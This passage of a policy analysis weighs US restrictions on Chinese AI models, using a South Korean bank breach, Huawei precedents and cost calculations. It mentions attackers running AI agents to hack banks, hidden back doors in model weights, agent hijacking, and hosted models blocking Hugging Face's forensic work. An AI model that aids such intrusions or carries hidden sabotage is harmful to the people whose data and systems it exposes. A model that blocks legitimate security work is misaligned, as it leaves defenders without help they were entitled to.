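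Some of this ability may have come from American models. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 or earlier (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

Distillation can make a model more dangerous as well as more capable, because the copy may gain a skill without the original's safeguards. Research cited by Just Security, an American law and policy journal, suggests this happens. The advisory covers how the developers built their models, not the risks to companies that use them.

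### The South Korean bank breaches

The committees call the hacking of several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 an early warning. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits leaked. KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

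CrowdStrike found the attacker's working files in folders left open on the internet. The attacker, probably a Chinese speaker, had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that probes networks for weaknesses largely on its own. Its main model was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. In other sessions, the attacker used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and with Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI.

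No American purchasing rule or ban on private use would have stopped this person, who was not an American company and had no federal contract. Nor would such measures stop a government-backed group. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published later in October, describes spies using the same tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

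The case is weaker evidence about published weights than the committees' account implies. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models. Such a company has records of the attacker's use and could in principle notice it and cut off the account. No supplier would have those records if the attacker ran the weights on a private computer. The breaches show that cheap AI helps criminals and that they mix Chinese and American products freely, but they don't show that open weights were essential.

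By reducing the number of American users, a ban might discourage Chinese labs from publishing weights and so leave criminals with weaker models in future. The effect would probably be small, because the labs earn nothing from companies such as Airbnb and have users all over the world. Zhipu's decision to delay GLM-5.3 suggests that a more direct approach would be to press developers not to publish their most dangerous models until defenders have had time to prepare.

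Defenders also need AI. Lee Eog-won, the head of South Korea's financial regulator, admitted that the response had fallen short even in some very basic areas, and said banks had "no choice but to use AI" to defend themselves. His agency is considering loosening the rules on the separation of banks' internal networks to allow this. A bank that cannot send customer records to an outside service may want a model it can run itself, and the best of those have mostly been Chinese. A ban on all domestic use would stop law-abiding defenders from using such models, while attackers would still have theirs.

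### Dependence on a supplier

In telecoms, the British government thought technical measures could largely manage every risk except dependence on the supplier. A downloaded AI model makes its user less dependent on the supplier than network equipment does, because the model's weights do not wear out and the software that runs them usually comes from someone else.

The risk with hosted access is closer to the risk with Huawei equipment, or worse, because a developer can switch off an API in a moment. In the earlier example of a system that saves $150,000 a month and takes six months to rebuild, a firm that rents the model and loses it overnight forgoes $900,000 in savings while it rebuilds. If the firm holds the weights, it can keep the old system running until the new one is ready, and loses only the engineers' time. Customers can also lose access to American models suddenly, as Anthropic's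 did in June 2026.

The terms for new versions are tightening, however. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. Large commercial users now face the separate agreements that the committees described. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Alibaba has long kept its top "Max" models closed. If Beijing limits foreign access, new releases might end. A company that objects to the new terms can keep using the version it has.

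A company stuck on DeepSeek's V4 Pro would fall further behind with each new release from its competitors' suppliers. CAISI (2026) rated V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. An old model also keeps its weaknesses. If an attacker finds a reliable way to hijack agents built on it, the company will receive no update, though it could retrain the model itself or add filters around it.

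These two problems may not be urgent for an assistant that already summarises support calls well enough. The company would have months to choose a replacement, which Huawei's customers might not have had if updates had stopped.

A ban imposes the cost of leaving now in order to avoid the risk of having to leave later. If leaving costs S today and would cost L later, and the chance of being forced out is q, the ban saves money on these grounds only if

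S < q × L

Suppose a firm could replace its one Chinese model for $600,000, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Beijing will stop the supply of new versions. Replacing it now saves money only if replacing it later would cost more than $2.4 million, four times as much. Replacement would cost that much if the firm built the model into three more systems of the same size in the meantime. The calculation leaves out the higher price of a substitute, and including it would make replacing the model now even less worthwhile.

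The committees' case depends on that kind of growth. They fear that American companies will build Chinese models into so many products that removal becomes as slow and expensive as it was with Huawei, while low prices discourage American developers from offering an alternative. A firm can keep L low while still using the model if it writes its software so that engineers can swap models and tests a substitute every few months. But each firm bears only its own switching cost, so it has little reason to consider whether an American alternative will exist when thousands of others need one at the same time.

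## Designing restrictions on foreign AI models

A ban on foreign AI models would be easier to carry out than the Huawei ban because firms can replace a model without physical work on phone masts, but harder because many firms don't know which models run inside the software they buy. A sensible restriction would therefore start with a few sensitive systems and require companies that sell AI products to trace the models those products use. The American proposals differ mainly in how far they go beyond this.

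### The main proposals

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the broadest package of recommendations in November 2026. It has five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit extraction, and working with allies on lasting rules. The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, but would not restrict most private use.

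The best argument for the package is that a company keeps the savings from a cheap model while the public bears much of the harm if the model proves unsafe. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front.

Senator Tom Cotton doubts that audits can rule out back doors and would ban foreign AI models for agencies and contractors. He also urged the administration to "actively nurture" open AI development in the United States, according to Semafor.

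The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opposes both a ban and inaction. Its *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) calls for evidence that agencies and companies can use to manage the risks, and for direct action against the Chinese developers, which CNAS accuses of relying on smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, similarly argued in testimony to the select committee that China's shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors push it to compete by illegitimate means. Action against developers costs American users little, but it does not affect weights they have already downloaded.

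Writing for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues for regulating conduct regardless of a model's origin. He wants prosecutors to pursue credential fraud and trade-secret theft, and accepts that the government can refuse to buy particular models. He points out that the US government also considered prohibition during the disputes over encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, and banned neither. Laws against fraud apply equally to American and Chinese companies, but prosecutors can seldom reach a developer in Beijing, and a fraud charge would not remove an undiscovered back door.

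Some legislators prefer official warnings. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Warnings cost little and let each firm judge its own risk. But the House intelligence committee's 2012 warning about Huawei did not stop small carriers from buying its equipment, which was cheap and worked.

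Critics can also call such warnings protectionist, especially if the same law promotes American models and the Commerce Department both promotes American AI and tests Chinese models. The government could respond by running the same tests on American and Chinese models and publishing every result, including those that favour a Chinese model. Firms would still have less protection than under a ban, because they could not apply for a waiver from a warning.

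### Scope

Section 889 made nearly a million contractors answer questions about equipment that very few of them had. The narrower Kaspersky rule of 2018 avoided this burden. The case for a narrow rule also applies strongly to AI models, because a firm may use dozens of programs that contain one.

In April 2025, the select committee recommended restricting agencies' and contractors' purchases of Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. The Department of Homeland Security has since taken a narrower step that covers only DeepSeek. Its order, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek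 products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The table compares three possible designs. "Hosted services" here means apps and programming interfaces that run on a Chinese developer's computers.

| | Ban on hosted services in sensitive systems | Contractor-use ban | Market-wide ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing models | Few systems | Contractors' systems and some of their suppliers' | Every system with a Chinese model |
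| Higher prices | Small, since published weights stay legal | Contractors pay, and agencies share the cost through higher bids | All users may pay, even those of American models |
| Delay | Little | Some firms stop bidding | Systems stop if rebuilding outlasts the deadline |
| Compliance | Network checks in a few places | Every contractor has to search | Firms have to trace derivatives and settle legal disputes |
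| Risks removed | Data sent to the developer, sudden cut-off | Also hidden behaviour, at contractors that comply | The same, at all firms that comply, but little misuse by criminals |
| Enforcement | Good, because administrators can block connections | Weak, because it relies on declarations | Weak, because firms already hold copies |
| Reversal | Easy | Possible, but contractors have already paid to switch | Hard, because firms have rebuilt and suppliers will defend their gains |

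Banning hosted services would not protect a sensitive system, such as the controls of a power station, from a hidden flaw in downloaded model weights. The government could extend the ban to the weights for such systems. The committees' proposal on high-risk infrastructure functions would do this without covering a utility's marketing department.

Restrictions can also exclude more than intended. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a draft AI clause from the General Services Administration because it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). That could have excluded American models too. The agency then made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and set the clause to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

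### A contractor whose supplier uses Qwen

A hypothetical engineering firm earns $2 million a year designing buildings for a federal agency. It answers customers' questions with a support tool rented from a software company. The tool runs on HelpDesk-2, a model that an American start-up made by retraining one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nobody at the engineering firm has heard of Qwen, and the firm doesn't use the tool in its federal work.

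If Congress copied Section 1532, the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban, the firm could keep the tool because that law covers only work on the contract. A contractor-use ban modelled on Section 889 would cover the firm's whole business, and lawyers would then have to decide whether HelpDesk-2 counts as Chinese. It probably does under Section 889's test of a "substantial or essential component", because the tool cannot work without the abilities that Alibaba gave the model. It probably also does under the proposed wider definition of "produced", because the start-up built HelpDesk-2 on weights that Alibaba had licensed.

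A firm would have to search its own records, but its invoices name only the software company. It would therefore declare, wrongly but in good faith, that it uses no Chinese model.

Suppose an independent developer discovers that a software tool runs on a banned model, much as one identified the model behind Cursor's Composer 2. A federal contractor using the tool would have to report the discovery almost at once. It could then switch to another tool, ask for a waiver, give up the federal work or persuade the software company to change the model. The software company would not have to do anything, because the ban binds only the contractor.

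Suppose the software company has 400 customers, 20 of them federal contractors. Four engineers could replace the model in three months for $240,000, or $12,000 per contractor. If the company refuses and each contractor spends $30,000 on moving to another tool, the contractors pay $600,000 and the other 380 customers still use Qwen. The agency gains almost nothing, because the tool never handled information about its buildings. If the firm had used the tool to store the building plans, a ban limited to contract work would also have covered the tool.

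Placing the duty on the software company would be cheaper, because it knows or can find out what it bought from the start-up. The Kaspersky rules did something similar for built-in antivirus engines.

### Provenance records

The FCC's replacement programme grew far beyond its first estimate, partly because the FCC had surveyed too few equipment owners. A government that wants to restrict AI models has even less information, because a download involves no sale and leaves no delivery record. Hugging Face hosts more derivatives of Qwen than of Google's and Meta's models combined, according to the American Action Forum. Nobody could keep a useful register of all these derivatives, and most probably never reach a customer.

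The AI bill of materials that the House committees want would move much of the search from buyers to sellers. Suppose each of the 987,978 firms in the latest Section 889 estimate uses 20 products with AI in them and needs an hour to question each supplier. At the government's 2020 wage rate of $94.76 an hour, the search costs

987,978 × 20 × 1 × $94.76 = $1.9 billion

If sellers publish lists of the models they use and a contractor needs only five minutes to check each product, the cost falls to about $156 million. The number of products and the checking times are invented, and sellers would also have to pay to maintain the lists. But each seller would do the work once for all its customers.

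The lists would depend on everyone in the chain answering honestly. They would also miss distillation, because a model trained on Qwen's answers contains none of Qwen's weights. A start-up could truthfully leave Qwen off its list even if its model had picked up some of Qwen's faults.

The DeepSeek order shows why the government has to define what counts as a derivative first. The order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That seems to include an American model that a start-up made by retraining DeepSeek. Read literally, it could also include a payroll program that contains no AI, if its programmers used DeepSeek to write the code.

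Section 1532 does not mention models that others build from DeepSeek's, so the same retrained model could be banned at a civilian agency but arguably legal for Pentagon work. More such differences are possible because, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains, the homeland security secretary issues exclusion orders for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issue their own.

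### Country of origin or tested behaviour

An AI rule based on origin would have the same problem as the FCC's router listing, which covered American companies as well as Chinese ones. Regulators would have to classify mixed cases such as American versions of Qwen or, in an example from Schnapper-Casteras, a derivative hosted by a European company.

Testing would let the government restrict models for their faults, regardless of where they came from. CNAS wants more evidence from such tests. It counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. DoorDash alone had deployed 25 Chinese model families. At that rate, if each report covered one family, CAISI would need about eight years to test all 25 once, and most of the models would be obsolete by then.

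A neutral rule would have to treat American open-weight models the same as foreign ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises the administration's voluntary safety review because it apparently excludes open-weight models, including those of Meta and the American start-up Reflection AI.

Tests can easily miss deliberate sabotage, but a model's origin gives some information about that risk, since the Chinese government has more power over a company in Hangzhou than over one in Paris. A government restricting foreign models could therefore judge models by their origin for the few systems where sabotage would be disastrous, and by their tested behaviour for the rest. A model that failed the tests would be unfit for an agency's email system even if it came from California.

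### Would acting early avoid another Huawei bill?

The House committees warn that waiting five years could lead to "another costly rip and replace effort", as quoted by IANS. Australia's early decision on Huawei partly supports this warning, because it avoided most of the removal cost that Britain and the United States later faced. The committees add that tracing AI derivatives is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

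An early ban mainly avoids the cost of replacing technology already in use. For AI, the higher price of substitutes is likely to matter more, and banning early makes users start paying it sooner.

Suppose 100 systems use Chinese models today. As in the earlier example of a software company, replacing the model in one system costs $240,000, and the permitted open-weight substitute costs $150,000 a year more than the Chinese model. If the government bans Chinese models now, firms have to replace 100 models and use the substitute in every later system. If it waits three years, firms avoid the substitute's extra cost during that time but then have to replace the model in every system built by then.

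If the number of systems doubles every year, firms will have 800 of them after three years. Replacing the models then costs 800 × $240,000, or $192 million. Under an early ban, the first 100 replacements cost $24 million. Firms then run an average of about 150 systems in the first year, 300 in the second and 600 in the third, which adds up to 1,050 system-years:

$24 million + 1,050 × $150,000 = $181.5 million

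| Growth in use | Replacement | Ban now | Ban in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Permitted open-weight model | $181.5m | $192m |
| Grows by half every year | Permitted open-weight model | $113m | $81m |
| Doubles every year | Leading closed model | $1,586m | $192m |

The early ban is slightly cheaper than waiting if use doubles every year and firms have a cheap substitute, but waiting is cheaper if use grows by half each year. With a leading closed model as the replacement, the early ban costs about eight times as much. The figures are not discounted, and discounting would favour waiting a little more.

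The outcome also depends on how the ban affects American developers. If an early ban gave them enough customers to match the Chinese price, it would cost only the $24 million for the first replacements, and the committees would be right about the cost. If the ban protected them from competition and they raised their prices, it would cost more. The table also leaves out security harm during the three years. A government that thinks serious harm is likely in that time could reasonably act early in any of these cases.

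AI systems also change much faster than telecom networks, so firms would replace many of the models even without a ban, and they wouldn't have to visit thousands of sites to do it. If the government gave notice of the later ban and half the 800 systems were due for a new model during the notice period, the extra replacement cost would fall to roughly $96 million, well below the cost of the early ban in the first row.

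The committees have a stronger argument about tracing. Derivatives will take longer to find in three years, when more companies have renamed, retrained and resold them. But they are already hard to trace, so a ban today would miss some of them. Requiring provenance records now would make a later ban cheaper and would give the government a count of affected systems before it decided whether to impose one. The requirement would cost much less than an early ban, and firms could keep their current models in the meantime.

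### Phase-out and waivers

Britain gave operators seven years to remove Huawei 5G equipment, so they could do much of the work during ordinary upgrades. The Department of Homeland Security told agencies to remove DeepSeek immediately or seek an exception. An immediate deadline makes sense for DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China and has many substitutes, but less sense for a downloaded model inside a larger system, where the data risk is small and engineers may need months to replace it.

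A government could block hosted services at once, forbid new uses of the weights in covered systems, and allow about a year to replace models already built into those systems. DoorDash estimated six months for its hardest case, but it is only one company and has many engineers, so a year would give smaller firms more time. The DeepSeek order encourages agencies to monitor traffic, log activity and flag anomalies until they finish the removal, and the same controls would suit a longer phase-out.

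Agencies had 60 days from the issue of that order to request an exception, with a "compelling justification" and a description of any alternative safeguards. The notice includes no rule for counting the 60 days, but if they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. The agencies may have received the order privately in July, but a supplier that learned of it in October would have been too late to help its customers request exceptions.

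Contractors face more uncertainty. After the first order under the same 2018 law, against the data-protection company Acronis, the National Law Review warned that contractors had to guess what counted as prohibited "use". An AI rule should define "use" before it takes effect, for example by specifying whether a contractor "uses" a Chinese model when an employee's search engine runs on one.

The narrow waivers that the House committees want should at least cover research and security testing, as Section 1532 does, because researchers cannot find flaws in a model they are not allowed to run. The Atlantic Council's account of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that emergencies should be covered too. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model only after hosted models blocked its forensic work. A security team responding to an attack cannot wait weeks for an official to approve a request,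 so a standing exemption for emergencies, like the Interior Department's for its grounded drones, would work better than individual waivers.

### Funding and substitutes

Reimbursing companies for replacing AI models would be harder to police than reimbursing telephone operators for replacing Huawei equipment. An FCC reviewer can compare an antenna invoice with a price list, but much of the cost of changing a model is engineers' time, and a company could easily bill for improvements it had already planned. The payments would also go to the firms that had relied most on Chinese models.

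Public money would probably achieve more if it paid for the substitute. Any firm can use an open-weight model once a developer publishes it, whereas a grant for a mast helps one operator. The proposals come closest to agreement on American open models. The committees, Cotton and the sponsors of the September bill all want the government to support them, and the Atlantic Council also wants better ones.

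The need for a government-funded American open-weight model seemed clear in November. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that month that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo soon afterwards, so the government should check what private companies will supply before it funds a competitor to them.

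To avoid repeating Florida's experience with police drones, a law could delay a ban until an independent tester finds a permitted model that does the same work within a stated price limit.

### Allies

EU countries decided separately about Huawei, and most were slow to act. An uncoordinated AI ban would work even less well, because anyone can download a model's weights from a website in another country.

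The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned in July that a ban would raise American firms' costs while foreign competitors kept access to the same models. A British software company could keep using Qwen and undercut an American one in both countries, unless the American ban also covered imported products that contain the model. To enforce that broader ban, American customs or trade officials would have to inspect the models inside foreign software.

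Common testing is easier to agree on than a common ban, because governments could share the tests and still make different decisions about what to ban. The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, and Schnapper-Casteras wants joint evaluation and security standards with European and other democratic allies. He recommends the European Commission's cybersecurity plan as a guide because it combines stronger model testing with the use of open-source models where appropriate. A shared provenance format would also save companies from having to prepare a new list for each country.

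### A review date

Restrictions tend to outlast the reasons for them. The order against Acronis, which covers contracts involving the intelligence agencies, has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The Section 889 rules were still interim after almost seven years, and the British government does not appear to have published the promised review of its powers over vendors.

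A decision based on tests can be wrong within a year because AI models change quickly, as the difference between CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 shows. A yearly review could run the same tests on current models, measure the price gap with permitted substitutes, and count the affected systems in the provenance records.

Congress could go further and let a ban expire unless it votes to renew it. This would force a decision, but some firms would keep their Chinese models in storage and wait for the expiry date. American developers might also hesitate to build substitutes if the market could reopen to Chinese competitors in two years. A ban that stays in force until a published review recommends a change gives both groups more certainty, but only if the law names the official who must publish the review and sets a deadline.
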